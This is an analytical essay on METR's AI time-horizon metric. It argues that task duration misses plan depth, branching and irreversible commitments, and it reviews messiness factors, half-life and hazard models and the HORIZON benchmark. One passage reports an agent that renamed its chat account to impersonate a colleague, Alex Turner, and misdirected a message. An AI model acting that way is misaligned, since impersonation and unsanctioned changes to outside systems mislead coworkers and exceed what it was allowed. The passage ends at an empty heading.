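# Plan depth, branching and irreversible commitments: what task duration does not measure

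## What time horizons measure, and the parts of a plan they leave out

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates has become standard evidence about the pace of AI progress. The time horizon is a duration metric, meaning a measure that rates tasks by how long they take.

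A task's duration does not measure how many choices affect the result, how many options each choice offers, how soon a bad choice becomes apparent, or whether anyone can undo it. A week of routine work may contain two or three choices that affect the result, while an hour of bargaining may contain a dozen. The omission matters most in open-world strategy, where an agent pursues a distant goal with partial information, nobody lists the options, and others respond to what the agent does.

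### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the hard tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

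METR then times skilled people as they attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its human time is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). A fourth person who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the figure. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, defended excluding failed attempts in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He said people fail for reasons that reveal little about the task, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool.

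Some tasks have no usable timings. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of the collection with 228 tasks and found that 29% of the human times were expert estimates rather than measurements. The times for long tasks are more doubtful because they are more often guesses, as Cotra (2026), a METR employee, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

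Next, the AI model attempts each task several times, inside a program that gives it tools and passes its actions to a computer. The original paper used about eight runs per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's page of running results, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

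Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the probability of success is σ(0), or 50%.

A small invented case shows the fit at work. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. The curve becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of task time. Odds of 80 to 20 give +1.39, and odds of 20 to 80 give −1.39. The line crosses zero midway between the two tasks on the logarithmic scale, at √(2 × 50) = 10 hours, so the model's 50% horizon is ten hours. The slope β is the drop in log-odds, 2.77, divided by the natural logarithm of 50/2, which is 3.22.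 That comes to 0.86, and with it the formula predicts 88% success on a one-hour task. (A real fit uses the whole collection, and no curve passes through every point.)

The model's 80% horizon is two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a successor doubles the 50% horizon to twenty hours with the same slope, its predicted success on a ten-hour task rises only from 50% to about 64%.

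The straight line is an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the relationship without it and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, a straight line describes the data fairly well. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

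### What the number means, and where it stands

A ten-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human labour, not how long a model can work unattended. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors defined the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that many people could split up and do at once.

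METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times have no prior knowledge of the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to make real fixes to METR's own software. A task that METR rates at two hours may therefore take someone who knows the code only a few minutes.

The original paper found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or nearly seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds at the start of that period, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes at the end. Rein said in the interview that a doubling every four months fits models from 2024 onward better, though this is only a best guess from few data points. METR's newest results on public models appeared in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.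 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the growth of some abilities as still exponential.

METR was short of long tasks all year. Cotra reported that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because of this shortage. By May, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America. One open-ended task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

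The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

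A time horizon is also specific to a kind of work. In its January note, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A software horizon is therefore not a sound basis for estimating horizons in sales, diplomacy or war planning.

### Why METR chose duration

Before 2025, comparing AI systems across many years meant comparing results from different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Each benchmark covered a narrow band of difficulty. Models failed it at first, but within a few years their scores were nearly perfect and no longer distinguished one model from another. In AXRP's interview, Rein explains that METR wanted a single vertical axis for the whole history. Human time can serve as that axis because a language quiz from the 2010s and a modern programming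 project both take a person some number of seconds or hours. The unit is also easy to grasp, since a manager who can't interpret a score of 60% on some benchmark still knows what an afternoon of an engineer's work is worth.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested three alternatives to duration: a rating from 1 to 10, the years of education a task calls for, or the share of people who succeed at it. Rein thought the rating and the success rate would mostly track expertise, which ordinary benchmarks already test well. Models could solve olympiad mathematics and still fail to book a flight, and Rein hoped that timing people who already have the expertise would give METR a measure closer to agency, the ability to carry a job through. One intuition behind the metric was the number of actions a task requires, which Rein expected to correlate with duration but called "very difficult to operationalize".

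Human time is partly a loose proxy for structure that METR had no good way to count. Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them. Rein cited one of METR's own tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, which requires a lot of expertise but relatively few sequential steps. Rein also said that task length explains a decent part of the variation in models' success, but that other factors clearly matter too.

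METR does consider structure at one point, when it decides what counts as a single task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, METR explains, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR therefore adds up the hours only if the later work depends on the earlier work, but the total does not measure how many dependent choices those hours contain.

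### A plan as a tree

Trees are the usual way to describe choices that depend on one another. The root is the starting state, and a state includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. An action leads from one state to another. A decision is a state with more than one available action, so the tree forks there. A plan is a route from the root to a state that satisfies the goal. If chance or other people also affect what happens, the planner does not choose the branch at some forks, and a complete plan needs an instruction for each branch that might come up.

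A grower has one bag of seed and wants a crop by autumn. In April the grower sows all of it in either the north field or the south field. In July, when the heat comes, the grower waters by can, hose or ditch. Two fields and three watering methods give six possible outcomes if the grower never changes method. The south field floods in August, and everything in it dies. The north field is dry, so a can doesn't supply enough water, but a hose or a ditch does. Two of the six outcomes therefore produce a crop.

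A consequential decision is a choice among real alternatives that changes the chance of reaching the goal. The grower's choice of field is consequential. The choice of watering method is consequential only in the north, because in the south the flood destroys the crop regardless. Plan depth is the number of dependent decisions in sequence between the start and the goal, which is two for the grower. METR's thousand separate mathematics problems would be no deeper than one of them, because no answer affects the next problem. The branching factor is the average number of options per decision across the task. Every route through the grower's tree has one decision with two options and one with three, so the branching factor is 2.5.

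These task-side measures describe what the job demands of anyone who attempts it, while agent-side measures describe what a particular agent does. One agent-side measure is lookahead depth, the number of steps ahead an agent considers before it chooses. A grower who considers only which soil is easier to dig has a lookahead depth of one, and may well pick the south field. A neighbour who thinks as far as August has a greater lookahead depth, though the tree is the same for both.

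Evidence delay is how much work an agent must do after a choice before it becomes clear which option was better. A farmer who waters poorly sees wilted leaves within a day, but one who plants the wrong field finds out only after wasting a summer of weeding and watering.

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state afterward with acceptable effort or expense. Switching from a watering can to a hose takes ten minutes, so the choice of watering method is reversible. Sowing is irreversible because picking the seeds back out of the soil, though possible in principle, would take too much work. A dead end is a state from which no route leads to the goal. The sown south field is a dead end from April onward, four months before the grower finds out. Sowing the north field is just as irreversible but doesn't lead to a dead end, so the two ideas need separate terms. Commitment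 under uncertainty means taking an irreversible action before knowing the facts that would settle the choice, as the grower would by sowing without waiting to see a flood map kept at the town hall.

Sowing takes one morning in either field, so the good branch and the ruined one take the same hours of labour until the flood. Another forty hours of weeding would make the job much longer without adding any branches to the plan.

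### Two tasks for comparison

Two invented tasks make it possible to calculate the difference. Task A, which takes a skilled engineer 40 hours, is to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Most of the hours go into writing scripts, copying records, running checks and repairing mismatches, which a competent engineer does in much the same way whatever happens. Three decisions are consequential: how to arrange the tables in the new database, whether to move the records all at once or in batches, and which record to trust when two conflict. The engineer can undo all three because the old database stays intact until the company signs off. A bad choice means repeating some hours of work, but the records are safe.

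Task B is a negotiation that takes a skilled person 90 minutes. Several suppliers compete for one contract, and the buyer settles its terms one at a time over twelve rounds, covering price, delivery date, penalties for lateness and so on. In each round, every supplier makes a sealed offer on that term, and the offer is binding once submitted. Each of a supplier's twelve offers is a consequential decision that limits what it can afford to offer later. For example, a low price in the first round leaves less money to cover a tight delivery date in the second. The suppliers learn who has won only after the last round.

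Task A, the migration, takes a human about 27 times as long as Task B, the negotiation. When the same horizon and slope are used for both tasks, METR's formula predicts that every model is more likely to succeed at the negotiation than at the migration.

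## How much of an agent's success task length fails to explain

METR's formula favours the 90-minute negotiation over the 40-hour migration because length is a good guide to success across METR's own tasks. For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models and compared that average with the logarithm of the human time. The R² was 0.83, so log time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. (Elsewhere the paper puts the figure at about 0.80.)

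This calculation overstates how well length predicts success. Averaging over many models and runs removes most of the luck and most of the quirks of particular models, so length is less reliable for predicting how one model will do on one task. The tasks also range from one second to 30 hours. Models from GPT-4 onward scored 97 to 100% on the 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, and 23 to 65% on HCAST, the 97 longer tasks that make up most of the rest. A gap that wide produces a high R² even if length predicts little among tasks of similar length, and Kwa and colleagues noted that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models.

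### Tasks that are easier or harder than their length

If task length alone determined a model's chance of success and every run were independent, a model's runs at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of cases. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore comes mostly from a mix of tasks the model nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails, and much less from tasks on which it has an even chance.

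Models also tend to do better or worse than task length predicts on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested this with the excess success rate, which is the difference between a model's observed success rate on a task and the rate its time horizon predicts, divided by the predicted rate. A model with a predicted success rate of 50% and an observed rate of 75% has an excess of 0.5. If only task length affected success, one model's excess on a task would not help predict another's. The average correlation between models' excess success rates was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for raw success rates. One model's excess therefore accounts for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in another's.

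Something other than recorded length therefore affects many models in the same way, but it need not be the plan's structure. Errors in the human times could also produce this pattern. Suppose a task takes most people one hour, but the only person who finished it took four. Every model will then do better on it than its recorded length predicts, so the models' deviations from the predictions will correlate.

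Errors of that size are common. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

The excesses would also correlate if the assumed curve were wrong. If the true relationship between log time and difficulty bends, every model will beat the straight-line prediction at some lengths and fall short of it at others. Nguyen and Fithian found such a bend in October 2026, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It is the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can vary. In their fuller model, a task's difficulty is the spline's value at its human time, plus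 one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old.

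Part of the flat stretch may come from the way METR times people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A twelve-minute task may therefore be no harder than a six-minute one if the extra time went to reading the instructions.

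Over the full range, Nguyen and Fithian still judged human time a strong predictor of difficulty for METR's software tasks. But they cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also warn that the linear trend may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, the maximum in the collection they analysed.

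An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. In its March note, METR reported that its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR dropped the 34 tasks whose text is public. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, each rated at eight hours, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

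### Sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues had their own guess about what length leaves out, which was that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI. Two contractors and a researcher then marked each factor present or absent for each of the longer tasks, and the number present became the task's messiness score. Twelve of the factors concern the setting, the scoring or the skills a task requires:

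| Factor | A task has it when |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or stands for a whole real job, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
| Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent has trouble telling whether its own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge some of the results |
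| Implicit generalizability required | the result has to serve a purpose that the instructions only imply, and the scoring checks this |
| Non explicit scoring description | the agent doesn't know exactly what earns points, which leaves it unsure how to proceed |
| No provided verification mechanisms | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer and must do real work to check it |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work in step with others or manage several live processes at once |
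| Self modification required | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self improvement required | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking required | the agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property accounts for much of the difficulty |

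The remaining four factors are close to the properties of a plan. For *irreversible mistake availability*, the raters imagined a performer at the 20th percentile of people who know the field but have no prior knowledge of the task. The factor is present if that person would have more than a 20% chance, during the first half of their working time, of making a mistake that permanently lowers the score they could achieve.

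A task is *not easily resettable* if the agent would struggle to return to the starting state, assuming it has done nothing obviously foolish such as deleting all its files. Retracing steps from a record of past actions counts as an easy reset, but a reset that works only if the agent planned for it in advance does not.

A task is *resource limited* if it meets two conditions. It must require a consumable that the agent can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses. Managing that consumable well must also matter more to the outcome than managing the standard allowances of time, money and tokens (the units of text a model processes).

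The last of the four, *is suboptimal behavior exploited*, applies when the agent competes against other agents or programs that exploit weaknesses in the agent or its output.

The 40-hour migration has none of these four factors, since the old database stays intact and nobody is trying to make the engineer fail. The 90-minute negotiation has at least three. A weak negotiator could easily give away too much in the first six rounds, no supplier can withdraw an offer, and each concession uses up money that the supplier needs later. The remaining factor, exploited behaviour, is debatable because sealed offers let rivals profit from a supplier's mistake but not search for one.

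A yes-or-no label records little about a task's structure. A negotiation with twelve binding offers gets the same mark for irreversible mistakes as one with a single binding offer. The factors also overlap. A five-guess limit alone can add three points, because each wrong guess uses up a resource, prevents a reset and may permanently lower the score.

### What the messiness score predicted

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues say that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

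They then took each HCAST task's observed success rate, subtracted the rate predicted from its length, and regressed the difference on the task's messiness score. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. The R² was 0.251, so the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain on these tasks.

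For a model with a ten-hour horizon and the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, METR's formula gives an 84% chance of success at the negotiation and a 23% chance at the migration. If the two tasks differ in messiness only by the negotiation's three extra factors, the regression lowers the negotiation's chance by about 24 points. The model should still do better at the negotiation, but by 36 points instead of 60. However, the regression gives every factor the same weight, so a binding offer lowers the estimate no more than an unusual file format does.

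Kwa and colleagues noted that the 8.1 points could be too high because they had picked factors they expected to hurt the models of the time, so the score was partly a list of known weaknesses. The figure could also be too low, because messier tasks in the collection tend to be longer, and the prediction from length therefore already includes some of the effect of messiness.

Making a task messier can improve an agent's success rate. In one HCAST task, the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a particular report. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The name in the original question differed slightly from the report's real name, and o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing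 and guessed. In the messier version it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

METR's main reply to the worry about messiness is that agents have improved at messier tasks too. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Messiness therefore seemed to delay progress rather than limit it, at least for tasks with messiness scores up to 8.

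These 2025 figures are all out of date. The best model in the paper was o3, with a horizon under two hours, and Kwa and colleagues expected corrections for messiness to work less well on models released much later. Some of the weaknesses they saw have since disappeared. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, including one called symbolic regression, required models to work out a hidden function when each probe of it was costly. In METR's March note, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one version of symbolic regression, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 83% of its runs.

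### Why METR's tasks can't show what irreversibility costs

Kwa and colleagues reported only the effect of the total score, so the 8.1 points are an average over whichever factors were common in HCAST. Estimating the effect of irreversible mistakes alone would require the raters' labels for each task. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, but these are enough only if they include those labels. Without the labels, researchers could apply the published definitions to the tasks whose text is public, but only 33 of those take a minute or longer, far too few to separate the effects of sixteen factors.

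Even a complete set of labels would do little to settle the question, because so few of the tasks have the relevant structure. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. A seed company that tests its wheat only in fields that never flood will find no relationship between flood tolerance and yield, however much floods matter to farmers.

METR's tasks are restricted in this way on most of the properties that distinguish a negotiation from a migration. Kwa and colleagues said that very few tasks punish single mistakes and few HCAST tasks involve a scarce resource. No task involves another autonomous agent, though five require the model to write code that can withstand an adversary.

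Suppose that 5 of the 97 HCAST tasks allow irreversible mistakes, and that success rates on tasks of equal length have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. (The 5 and the 30 are invented.) Comparing those 5 tasks with the other 92 would give a margin of error of about 27 points. If success were estimated to be 8 points lower on the 5 tasks, the true effect could be anything from a 35-point drop to a 19-point gain.

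METR left out punishing tasks, in which a single mistake can ruin the attempt, partly to save money, since an attempt that a person ruins early produces no usable time. Even if METR had included these tasks, its human times would miss much of the risk of an irreversible mistake, because they count only successful attempts. Suppose ten people attempt a task, six ruin it beyond repair in the first half hour, and the other four finish in two hours. The task gets a human time of two hours, the same as a task that all ten people finish in two hours.

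Submitting an answer is the one common step in HCAST that an agent can't take back, and agents often do it too early. Kwa and colleagues read 32 of o1's failed runs and classed 16 as premature abandonment, meaning the model gave up and submitted nonsense or submitted work without checking it. They blamed poor planning or a poor choice of tools for only 6. Among 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4, the figures were 8 and 4. o1 failed most often at this irreversible step, which is suggestive, but its failures also came on harder tasks than GPT-4's, where any model has more reason to give up.

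### Work outside the collection, and judgement without quick feedback

If task length misses much of what determines an agent's success, horizons estimated from real work should be much shorter than METR's. Naam (2026) argues that they are in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, he puts METR-style estimates at 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being far messier.

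The comparison is rough because the METR-style figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure them directly. METR also times outsiders, who are much slower than people who know the code. If the companies' human times come from their own staff, familiarity with the work could account for much of the gap.

METR has since begun to test some of what its original task collection left out. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models often couldn't tell whether a solution was right unless they had a quick way to check it, such as a test program. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design any test that METR's staff found useful.

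Newsroom America's summary links this weakness to the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A model trained this way could become very good at long tasks with checkable answers while remaining poor at short tasks whose results are hard to check.

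The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but plan depth and irreversibility can't explain why, because scoring an argument is a single judgement with no later steps that depend on it and nothing to undo. The result therefore doesn't show that models are bad at plans whose consequences appear late.

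## Counting the decisions that matter

Ranking the two invented tasks by their number of consequential decisions reverses METR's order, since the migration has three and the negotiation has twelve. The simplest way to estimate the chance of success from that number is to adapt a model that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, first built for task duration in minutes.

### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a skilled human would take. If this constant failure rate, called the hazard rate, is λ per minute, and a task of t minutes is divided into N equal pieces, the agent's chance of failing in any one piece is about λt/N. The agent has to get through every piece to finish, so its chance of success is about (1 − λt/N)^N, which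 approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get smaller.

Under a constant hazard, success halves at regular intervals, as the number of atoms does in a radioactive sample. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is its half-life:

success = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of ten hours would complete the 90-minute negotiation 90% of the time and the 40-hour migration 6% of the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one in four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

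An hour of work carries the same risk of failure whether it is one 60-minute job or six 10-minute jobs. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, but didn't test this formally. If the curve is right, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

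### From minutes to decisions

The same reasoning works with decisions as the unit. Suppose a task has n consequential decisions, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the decisions are independent, and one wrong choice loses the task. Then

P = p^n

With p = 0.95, the agent succeeds at the migration 86% of the time (0.95³) and at the negotiation 54% of the time (0.95¹²), although the migration takes about 27 times as long. The agent's half-life is about 13.5 decisions.

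The two versions of the model make the same predictions if decisions come at a steady rate per hour. The migration has one decision every 13 hours, and the negotiation has one every seven and a half minutes. Task length would predict success well across tasks with similar rates, but poorly across a set that included both of these.

The per-decision formula also ignores routine work, which makes the migration look easier than it is. Suppose each hour of either task carries a 1.2% chance of a mistake that ruins the task, such as a script that silently drops records. The agent would then succeed at each task about 53% of the time. The number of decisions therefore leads to different success rates only if the agent is very reliable at routine work or catches its own mistakes.

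### Does the failure rate change during a run?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard and accepted a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, success = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would complete 35% of its twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

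If the hazard really fell during a run, later decisions would be safer than earlier ones, and p^n would be too pessimistic about long plans. But we can't infer this from a curve fitted across different tasks. If half of all tasks were easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half were hard, with a 50% chance, the success rate would be 74.5% on one-hour tasks, 61.5% on two-hour tasks and 54.8% on three-hour tasks. The apparent hazard would drop from 25.5% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 11% in the third, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

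Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's slope β is below 1, as in the earlier example (0.86), the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases, because their outcomes agree more often when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

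That result depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao tested this on chains of simple sums, where each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when its task grew from 48 steps to 96.

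Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions. When Zhao gave it the correct answer to step 24 and posed the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to its level on a short task. In the formula, p fell as n rose. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect in real agent work is unknown.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the p^n form on 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks, using nine models that are now old. It fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 model-task combinations, but its predictions could be far off. In one task, the agent follows a chain of links and learns each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of its runs with 8 links, which implies 76% with 16 links if p stays the same, but it succeeded in only 13% of those longer runs.

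Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. But the agents rarely recovered from an error, and a wrong balance in step five of a bookkeeping task makes later balances wrong too. Accuracy would then fall even if later steps were no harder than early ones.

### Decisions that are unequal or linked

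Using a single p also obscures differences between decisions. Suppose the supplier gets eleven of the negotiation's twelve decisions right 99% of the time, but gets the opening price right only 50% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance of getting all twelve right falls from 54% to 45%. For a given average, the chance of getting every decision right is always lower when the odds vary between decisions.

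Links between decisions can matter more. A supplier who has misjudged its own costs may get every offer wrong for the same reason. It would get all twelve offers right 95% of the time if its mistakes always occurred together, but only 40% of the time if each failed negotiation contained exactly one mistake. Knowing that p is 0.95 and n is 12 therefore only narrows the chance of getting every offer right to between 40% and 95%. For the migration's three decisions the range is 85% to 95%, so the calculation is much more reliable for tasks with few decisions.

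The formula also counts any wrong choice as failure of the whole task. The engineer can undo all three decisions in the migration, and an agent that caught and reversed 80% of its mistakes would raise its effective p from 0.95 to 0.99.

### What researchers count

Researchers who study long tasks rarely count consequential decisions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as its number of "sequential decisions, actions, or environment interactions", but these three counts can differ widely. The table gives four counts for each of the two invented tasks, with made-up figures for the actions.

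| Count | Migration | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions an agent took | 600 | 60 |
| Fewest actions that could finish the task | 250 | 24 |
| Consequential decisions in sequence | 3 | 12 |
| Changes made to outside systems | 1 | 12 |

The migration looks harder by either count of actions, and the negotiation looks harder by the other two counts.

The number of actions taken depends on the agent, and it grows when the agent does badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The paper describes a published run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contains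 98 actions but only two changes to outside systems, the new account name and the misdirected message.

Counting outside changes identifies the harm in that run, but it would miss a choice that changes nothing outside the agent, such as settling on a wrong plan. It would also include harmless changes, such as saving a draft to a shared folder.

### HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark built around a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, which is the fewest actions that could finish it. H* is a property of the task, so finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8 even if an agent clicks fifty times.

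Their other main measure, compositional depth (s), is less clear. They define it as the largest number of decision points on any path through the task, and give a purely sequential task a depth of 1. But they assign a depth of 3 to "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results", which contains only one choice. In their graphs, s is the number of subtasks joined together.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. *Depth extension* inserts steps that even an optimal agent can't skip, such as one or two permission checks in a command-line job. *Breadth extension* joins several independent tasks into one, so the combined task's H* is the sum of theirs plus any actions needed to switch between tasks and check them.

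Neither method isolates plan depth. A compulsory permission check adds an action, but there may be no real alternative to it. Joining independent tasks adds decisions but no depth, because the choices in one task don't depend on those in another.

The benchmark covers websites, command-line work, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 runs from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and 36% of the runs succeeded. Success rates dropped sharply in all four domains after a few extensions, earliest on websites and with the robot arms.

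The robot tasks, which involve moving and stacking coloured cubes, show how steep the drop was:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Next level | Next level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

If the second level meant doing two subtasks, each as reliably as the first level, GPT-5 would succeed 86% of the time and Claude 93%. The reported percentages appear to be based on 27 attempts each, so they are rough, but chance can't explain gaps of 45 points or more. Either the added subtasks must have been harder, or combining subtasks made every one harder, as Zhao found with sums.

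The choice of starting tasks exaggerates the drop for websites and the command line. Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini had succeeded every time in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so GPT-5-mini would have failed some of them on another attempt even without an extension.

An AI judge then classified 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's as planning errors. This category includes steps in the wrong order and badly chosen subgoals, but also commands that crash because of a typo, so the percentages are not the share of failures caused by bad decisions.

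### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

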